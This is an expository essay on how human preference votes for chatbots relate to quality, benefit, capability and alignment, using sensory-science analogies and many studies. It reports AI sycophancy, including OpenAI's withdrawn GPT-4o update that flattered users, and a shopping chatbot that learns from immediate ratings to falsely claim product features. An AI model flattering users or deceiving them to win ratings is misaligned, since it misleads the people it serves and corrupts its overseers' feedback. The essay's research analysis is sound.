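Some experts judge a product's overall quality rather than describe it or report how much they like it. Dairy graders traditionally do this for cheese. According to Marsili, one or two trained experts usually score a product's appearance, flavor and texture by checking for an established list of defects, and nobody repeats the evaluation. The method gives a busy dairy a quick check on quality, but Marsili considers it generally unhelpful for developing products that consumers will accept.

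A grader and a descriptive panelist may detect the same bitterness, but they do different things with it.

| Assessor | What the assessor might report about a slightly bitter cheese |
|---|---|
| Descriptive panelist | Bitterness is 4 out of 15 |
| Grader | Bitterness is a defect, so the cheese loses points |
| Consumer | "I like it" or "I don't like it" |

A cheese grader's score depends partly on a rule about what cheese should be like. *Sensory analysis of dairy foods*, a 2007 review, therefore treats grading and trained-panel analysis as different methods with different results, and aims in part to explain the difference.

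Consumers don't necessarily judge by the same rule as trained graders. FoodNavigator's *Focus on consumer tastes, urges study* (2006) describes a Norwegian experiment in which expert dairy assessors scored cheeses for quality, and consumers' reactions to some of the cheeses differed notably from the experts' predictions. The experiment appears to be the one in *Perception of cheese* (Hersleth, Ilseng and colleagues, 2005), which compared quality scoring, descriptive analysis and consumer responses. McBride and Hall had already stated the conclusion in the title of a 1979 paper, *Cheese Grading versus Consumer Acceptability: An Inevitable Discrepancy*.

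In an olive oil study that Ares and Varela cite, experts counted fusty, musty and rancid flavors as defects, but most consumers liked the oil more when it had them. The experts had probably learned to recognize these flavors and associate them with spoilage. Teaching consumers to recognize rancidity wouldn't necessarily make them dislike it, because they would also have to accept that it makes an oil worse.

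Experts who choose the better of two chatbot responses act more like graders than like a descriptive panel. Their choices combine what they noticed with a professional standard. When ordinary users disagree with them, the users may have missed something, or noticed it and not cared. A researcher can separate these explanations by asking both groups to describe the responses as well as choose between them.

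### Labelers who learn to agree with researchers

Two early OpenAI projects on summarization illustrate why developers began to train labelers more closely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained models on labelers' choices between summaries. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source while skipping irrelevant introductions, and labelers rated the results highly. Copied sentences are easy to recognize as accurate, and the researchers suspected that the labelers were relying on simple rules of thumb.

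For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked closely with their labelers to bring the labelers' judgments in line with their own. They gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and kept checking how often the labelers agreed with them. On a subset of the data, labelers agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

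In sensory science terms, the researchers were training for conformity, which suited their purpose because they wanted the model to learn their own idea of a good summary. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the labelers had got better at noticing omissions and errors or had just learned which summaries the researchers preferred. The earlier labelers may have noticed the copying and not minded it. The researchers could have tested whether labelers learned to notice more by asking them to list each summary's errors before and after the training and checking whether the lists became more accurate.

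The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of the pairs, so their judgment wasn't a single standard that a labeler could learn. Labelers matched the researchers slightly more often than the researchers matched one another, perhaps because the labelers learned the preferences that most of the researchers shared.

### Translators who mark errors

Machine translation allows a similar comparison because researchers had both crowd ratings and detailed expert analysis of the same systems. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examined English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from a 2020 competition. Professional translators read the translations in context and marked each error with its type and severity. A formula turned these errors into a score, usually counting a major error five times as much as a minor one.

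When professionals marked errors in translations, the resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings. The professionals' marks put human translations clearly ahead of machine translations, while the crowd's ratings did not. Some automatic measures also matched the professionals' ranking better than the crowd's ratings did.

This method separates perception from values more cleanly than an overall verdict does, because the translators mark the errors and the researchers' formula weights them. A publisher who cared more about style than the researchers did could change the weights and rank the systems again without asking anyone to reread a translation. Translators may still disagree over whether an unusual phrase is an error, so some of their values remain in the marks.

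The professionals probably noticed more errors than the crowd did, because detecting a mistranslation requires a good knowledge of both languages, and someone without it can miss a wrong meaning in a fluent sentence. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals give simple quality scores without marking errors, and those scores agreed with the error-based ranking better than the crowd's did. The professionals' advantage therefore didn't come only from the list of errors or its weights. The crowd workers didn't mark errors, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from errors they missed and how much from errors they noticed but forgave.

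### Endorsement in emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary raters to do the descriptive task themselves. The study used nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviors. A statistical analysis of the responses sorted these into three groups:

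- Soothing includes acknowledging the user's feelings and affirming the user's worth.
- Reframing includes offering another interpretation of events or gently questioning the user's moral judgment.
- Endorsing includes agreeing with the user's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame.

The difference between soothing and endorsing is easy to miss. Telling a user who is angry with a roommate that the anger is understandable is soothing. Adding that the roommate is selfish also endorses the user's view of the roommate, when the model has only the user's account. Chi and colleagues worry that this could make a conflict worse, although they did not measure what happened afterward. They accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

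Raters first marked whether each behavior was present, then scored its strength from 1 to 4. This distinguishes raters who missed a behavior from those who saw it but considered it mild. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated all the responses. Both the friend and the therapist versions soothed more than the default. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite.

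Two clinically trained annotators from a university counseling program then rated 60 of the responses. A group of 94 American adults without clinical training rated the same 60 and 30 others, with about three people rating each response. For the responses on which the two trained annotators agreed, the researchers compared their rating with the majority lay rating.

| Behavior | Present, and lay majority noticed it | Absent, and lay majority agreed |
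|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The 60% is based on 18 of 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. At these rates, if endorsement were present in 30 of 100 cases, lay raters would catch 18, miss 12 and see endorsement in about 10 cases where the experts saw none.

The study asked people directly whether the behavior was present, so the missed cases can't be explained by raters who noticed it and didn't mind. But the missed cases are failures of perception only if the experts were right, and the experts agreed least about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well (0.41) as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging reduces individual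 error, so this doesn't show that lay raters are as good as experts, but it does suggest that the definition of endorsement is hard to apply even with clinical training.

Individual lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement (0.08), which makes a majority of three a fairly unstable measure. More raters per response, or better-prepared ones, might have caught more of the 30 instances. Food panelists practice with clear examples of each attribute before anyone compares their scores, and Ares and Varela would probably want to see how these raters did after a short session with side-by-side examples of soothing and endorsing.

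The AI judges agreed with the experts' average more closely than the lay raters did, at 0.63 for Qwen and 0.65 for Claude. In this study, they worked somewhat like a descriptive panel, applying a fixed rubric to thousands of responses. But as Chi and colleagues note, two language models may share blind spots about text that another language model wrote. Sixty responses are too few to reveal all of them.

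Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can hide differences in endorsement. That seems right, but the averages don't show whether people like being endorsed. In the full set of responses, the friend version agreed with the user's account of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version did, so in most cases the two didn't differ in this. The therapist version also reframed and soothed more, which people may have liked enough to offset whatever they thought about endorsement.

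The same raters also completed the nine-part rubric. If they did so before rating helpfulness, Wilson and Schooler's course study suggests that the rubric could have made the three versions seem more alike. The raters were also reading about a stranger's troubles, and someone asking about their own roommate might notice endorsement even less and enjoy it more.

### Expert writers and lay readers

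Creative writing has no agreed list of errors, so it is harder to say that anyone has missed something. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 159 expert and lay readers compared passages by AI models with passages by writers trained in graduate writing programs, without knowing who or what had written them. Each passage imitated one of 50 award-winning authors.

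When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for how well they captured the author's style. Lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passages on both measures, strongly for style and more modestly for quality. Lay readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI passages.

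The reversal makes it unlikely that the experts were simply hostile to AI writing. They seem to have objected to something in the first set of AI passages that the extra training removed. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that this was a set of habits typical of AI writing, such as frequent clichés.

Experts may have noticed clichés that lay readers overlooked, because people who read and edit a lot of prose have seen the same phrases many times. Tasting panelists similarly learn to recognize an off-flavor from reference samples. But lay readers may also have recognized the clichés and either enjoyed them or not considered them a fault. Writing programs teach students to spot clichés and to avoid them, so this training could affect whether readers notice clichés or how they judge them.

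Choices alone can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could also ask another group of lay readers to underline every phrase that seemed overused, then compare their underlining with the experts'. If lay readers underlined far fewer phrases, perception would explain at least part of the gap. If they underlined the same phrases and still liked the passage, the experts would have different taste, and a developer would have to decide whose taste the model should satisfy.

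## Liking an answer now and benefiting from it later

A reader who likes a model's answers today may like them less after a month. Food companies face a similar problem when they choose between a brief tasting, where people rate a small sample, and a home-use test, where people use the product as they normally would for days or weeks before rating it. People might like a sip of a very sweet drink but not a whole bottle, and neither test measures whether the drink is healthy.

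The same three quantities apply to a chatbot's answer. Suppose a traveler chooses response B, which has a neat table but omits the leap day, and books a hotel using its total.

| Quantity | When to measure it | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Liking at first reading | As soon as the answer appears | The traveler likes the table and the steps |
| Satisfaction after use | After the traveler acts on the answer | The traveler is annoyed to lose the room a day early |
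| Measured benefit | After the outcome, without relying on the traveler's opinion | The booking is one night short |

People can also be wrongly satisfied with an answer after using it. If the hotel quietly adds a free night, the traveler may never learn that B was wrong and may remember it as a good answer. A preference comparison usually records only which answer someone liked better on first reading.

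### A month with the same chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some people got a "relationship-seeking" version that joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in them. Others got a cold, formal one. The researchers made all the versions from one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity, so the versions differed in little else.

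In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout the month. First-session ratings therefore overstated how much more engaging people would later find the warm versions.

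Kirk and colleagues also separate liking from *wanting*, the desire to continue an experience, which can persist as the pleasure fades. To measure wanting, they asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. People who used relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher, and the difference grew over the month. These people also reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship. Yet four weeks with these versions had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

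For most participants, liking and wanting moved in the same direction, but 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting because most of its rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that growing attachment can also be healthy, since the excitement of a good friendship fades too. They are more concerned because participants also felt less understood over the weeks.

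These results complicate the use of return visits as an alternative to votes. A developer who rewards return visits may be rewarding how much users want the conversations, even if they no longer enjoy or benefit from them.

### Whether voters reward agreement

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, could also please people now and harm them later. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether workers preferred it in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response workers chose, with the responses' other attributes held constant. Workers were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

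But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labelers 92% of the time. The last column below is calculated from their figures and leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

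| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable response when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They think this undermines the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human feedback.

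Their figures support that conclusion better for Anthropic's data than for Arena's. In Anthropic's data, the share of preferred responses that agreed more exceeded the share that agreed less by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. On Arena, the same margins were 14.2 and 23.4 points, so voters favored agreement more when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter than when the user was right about a fact. Arena's margin was also roughly twice as large for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) as for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

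Sycophancy can come from the prompt as well as from votes. Placing a profile matching the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

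OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable responses.

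Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

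The testers noticed something odd about the model but had no scale on which to record it. If they had rated a defined attribute, such as how often the model endorses a user's doubtful claims, OpenAI could have compared their ratings with the favorable user data. Such a scale would still depend on raters who can recognize endorsement, which untrained raters often fail to do.

OpenAI published no figures and described its explanation as an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Those ratings aren't preference comparisons, though both record a reaction soon after reading. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

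### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault. The readers had blamed that person, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or didn't.

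The table shows how the sycophantic condition changed average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Quality of the response | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labeled as human or AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

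People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who got the non-sycophantic version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

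Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are not preference comparisons. They do suggest that votes would favor the sycophantic version. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in quality ratings may therefore come from participants disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery.

Whether people who refuse to apologize are worse off depends on whether they were at fault. The forum's verdict is some evidence of fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody judged the real ones. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. They measured what people intended to do but did not follow up to see whether anyone reconciled.

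Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a more sycophantic chatbot can be less popular. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version told to be more sycophantic, and some with no chatbot.

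The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in its advice outweighed the flattery. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

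Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point," a term food researchers use for the amount of sugar or salt people like best. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people liked moderately relationship-seeking versions better than the most extreme one. Voters may therefore reward some flattery but punish too much. A quarrel with a friend also differs from an investment decision because apologizing can hurt a person's pride.

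### Preferred help and faster work

Researchers can measure benefit more directly when a task has a correct answer and they can time people doing it. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, and others had a model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat reply, which are signs of immediate preference.

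| | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Change in time per task, compared with no AI | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |

Programmers accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama 34B, but those using it finished tasks faster than those using the smaller CodeLlama. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about twice as long to arrive. A slow model could reasonably irritate users and still help them work faster.

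The mismatch is less certain than it looks in the table. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model, so this measure matched the time savings better than acceptance did.

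*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences more directly. In the study, 126 people answered 300 math and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, people saw two plans and voted for the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then had to use one of the two, chosen at random.

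Some people are better at math than others, so the researchers adjusted for skill with a formula from educational testing:

`P(correct) = σ(γ × (θ − β))`

Here θ is a person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a particular plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. The function σ is the curve used in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers combined accuracy with the time people took on correct answers, so the plan with the lower β helped more.

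Votes predicted the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time. People also did about equally well with plans they had voted for and plans they had voted against, so differences in which plans suit which people don't fully explain the poor prediction. Voters favored shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success. Some plans failed because people made mistakes while following valid steps, and such mistakes are hard to foresee when reading a plan.

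Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured helpfulness. They had checked the quality of all the plans, so the two plans in many pairs probably differed little. They also had only about seven attempts per plan on average, so they will sometimes have misidentified the better plan, and even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

People can misjudge how much AI helped them even after they finish a task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random subset. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

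AI coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' mistaken impression matters more here, because it shows that people surveyed after using a tool can be wrong about even the direction of its effect. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) notes that randomized trials have found mixed effects on productivity, which vary with people's experience, the tool and the study design.

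A similar gap could appear in learning. A student may prefer a full solution to a hint but remember less a week later. Testing this would require an exam taken without the model. Conlon and Schwardmann cite 2025 research on work in which AI raised short-run productivity but reduced longer-run gains.

### Asking again when the outcome is known

One remedy is to collect feedback after people learn how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight feedback and test it with a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three televisions have it.

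Training on immediate ratings can reward a shopping chatbot for falsely saying that one of the televisions has a feature the customer wants, much as it can reward an assistant for hiding errors from a rater. Liang and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems optimize for it.

Their method simulates the outcome before asking for a rating. It has four steps:

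1. The chatbot advises a customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy.
3. A separate simulation shows whether the purchase met the customer's needs.
4. The customer rates the chatbot.

The simulation does not use what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Even an imperfect simulation removes that incentive, although the chatbot could still learn other bad habits from the simulation's mistakes.

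Language models played the customers during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. The researchers also scored the true value of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. For a suitable item, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the person paid, so paying $500 when a suitable item was available for $400 scored 0.8.

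| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so an ordinary preference test would probably have missed a large difference in benefit. However, the shopping task makes that difference unusually easy to produce, because its customers can't check anything the chatbot tells them, while real shoppers can often read a product description.

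Hindsight feedback also misses some mistakes. In the test with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not lose points for it. Training on such feedback could make a chatbot too cautious.

Waiting for real outcomes avoids the errors of a simulation but takes longer and risks losing participants. Kirk and colleagues needed a month to collect their ratings, and about 11% of participants didn't complete the study. If unhappy users are more likely to drop out, the remaining ratings will be too favorable. Some outcomes take years or depend mostly on things other than the advice, as when someone follows career advice just before a recession. Liang and colleagues add that it would be unethical to let people suffer serious harm just to find out how they would rate the advice. They also concede that a simple simulation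 may not capture decisions with many stages.

### When a first impression is a good guide

Immediate preferences sometimes predict benefit well. Customers' first ratings were significantly correlated with the true value of their decisions when the chatbot was trained on hindsight, but not when it was trained on immediate ratings. Both groups of customers had the same needs and saw the same kinds of products, but the hindsight-trained chatbot was more truthful, so the customers who used it had more accurate expectations.

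Conlon and Schwardmann found that people could anticipate where AI would help them. Before each decision, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. People tended to ask for help on tasks where they later found it more useful. This compares their predictions with their satisfaction rather than with measured benefit. There was no evidence that people preferred to use AI where it would push them further toward their initial leanings.

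In both cases, people had a fairly accurate idea of what they would get. A first impression should be most reliable when the person has already received the benefit before voting. Someone who laughs at a limerick has what they asked for, and a programmer who runs a short script before voting has seen whether it works. But the traveler has to vote on response B before reaching the hotel, and learns about the missing night only at the end of the stay.

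## What a preference win shows about capability and about alignment

Votes do not directly measure a model's capability or alignment, though people often infer one or the other when a model wins more votes than its rivals. A model can gain votes without improving on either. Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well and it is trying. Alignment is how well its behavior and aims fit what its users and developers intend, including when nobody can check.

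### Five ways to win the same vote

Suppose a new model beats its predecessor in 60% of comparisons. At least five causes could produce that win rate, and isolating each one requires a different comparison. The base model in the table is the model after its first, general training on text.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The new model is more capable | Give both models tasks with checkable answers, using the best prompt for each |
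| It makes better use of capability it already had | Compare one base model before and after further training, and also with a better prompt |
| It presents its answers more attractively | Show raters the same content in two styles |
| It agrees with raters more | Have users with opposite views ask the same question, and see whether the answer changes |
| The prompts or voters happened to suit it | Keep the same models and change the mix of prompts or voters |

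The last cause, the mix of prompts, can reverse a result even if neither model changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulates two models, B and D. B beats D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on another. If 80% of prompts are of the first type, B wins 76% of all votes. If 80% are of the second type, B wins 34%. Arena's real prompts have shifted too. The paper found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The effect of voters' dislike of refusals also depends on the mix, because a model that seldom refuses gains most where many people ask for forbidden things.

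Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Each comparison used the same model in two modes, so any difference came from the extra reasoning and its side effects, such as a longer wait. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had no decisive advantage overall, because few users asked anything difficult. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts, and reasoning tasks made up 4.0%. An engineering firm could therefore find the thinking version clearly better, even though the average voter hardly noticed a difference.

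### A small model that raters preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made its InstructGPT models by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and comparisons. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

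Greater capability can't easily explain this preference, because the small model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3. A better explanation is that GPT-3 often failed to use what it knew. Its developers had trained it to predict the next word on web pages, so it tended to continue a request instead of fulfilling it. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more suggestions for stories, while the large InstructGPT model wrote the story.

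Ouyang and colleagues also compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no help | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that put it into an instruction-following mode | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained further on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained further on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

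A prompt adds no lasting knowledge to a model, so the difference between the 85% and 71% win rates shows how much GPT-3 gained just from better instructions. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the prompt cut the gap roughly in half, from 1.73 to 0.90. A better prompt might have narrowed it further, since the researchers chose theirs through a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for good ones.

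The amount of computing used for the extra training supports the same conclusion. For the largest model, it took 60 units, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Less than 2% more computing is unlikely to have taught the model much about the world, but it could have taught it to answer questions.

A favorable choice of labelers or prompts explains less of InstructGPT's win over GPT-3. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as labelers who had produced some. The main test used prompts that customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

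Presentation can't explain all of the preference win either. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the gains were uneven. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had won the preference comparison against a much larger GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. Training on preferences also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in reduced these losses, but some scores stayed below GPT-3's.

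### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In the InstructGPT project, training made a model's answers more useful to people without adding to its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that people could also approve of answers that were often wrong. The researchers trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT, using a broad collection of its responses, and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

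The researchers then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions with short answers. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model size | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation of answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation also didn't improve the models' scores on a test of general knowledge or on one of programming, but it did change how they wrote. Before imitation, the base model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After the most training, it used one in 81% of them, about as often as a second response from ChatGPT did (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT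 did, but the content was completely inaccurate.

The drop on Natural Questions may exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because the scoring required an exact match with a short reference answer. A model trained to chat could lose points on questions it could still answer correctly. The researchers suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of the tests. But such a conflict can't explain why raters put the models so close to ChatGPT when the models hadn't improved on any of the broad tests.

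The raters were, however, responding partly to a real improvement for users, since the imitation models stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the raters never saw a kind of task on which ChatGPT was much stronger. The ratings partly reflected capability. They rose with the size of the base model but soon leveled off as the researchers added more imitation data.

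The last column of the table shows that training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions closed much of the gap, so imitation can improve a narrow skill. A test of the skill shows whether this has happened, which a preference win on mixed prompts does not.

### What a correlation across models shows

Votes and capability usually rise together, despite these two exceptions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the two are related. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models' scores varied most. That dimension captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then checked whether other benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

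| Benchmark | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, where AI judges stand in for human preferences | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.668 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so Arena tracked capability almost as well as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that preference benchmarks largely measure capability. They warn that a company could present an ordinary capability gain as safety progress, a practice they call "safetywashing."

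That conclusion is about differences among 26 models, and it doesn't show what any single voter responded to. Suppose that among five companies, each richer one builds a more capable model and also pays for more polished answers. Voters who judged by polish alone would still rank the models in exact order of capability.

A preference ranking can correlate strongly with capability even if each vote provides little information about it. Suppose nine votes in ten are coin flips and the tenth always goes to the more capable model. That model then wins 55% of the time, and with enough votes the ranking would match capability exactly.

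Restricting the range of capability also lowers the correlation. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. If a correlation of 0.62 comes from capability plus unrelated influences, it falls to about 0.25 among models whose capability varies a third as much. A buyer choosing between the top two models on a leaderboard is comparing models within a narrow range like this.

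Newer figures vary widely. The raw ranking from the French votes matched the broadest benchmark about as closely as Arena's ranking matched capability. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found much weaker links among large models when they compared preference rankings with rankings by average score on five standard benchmarks. They also tried weighting each benchmark question separately, with weights chosen to predict the preferences for other models.

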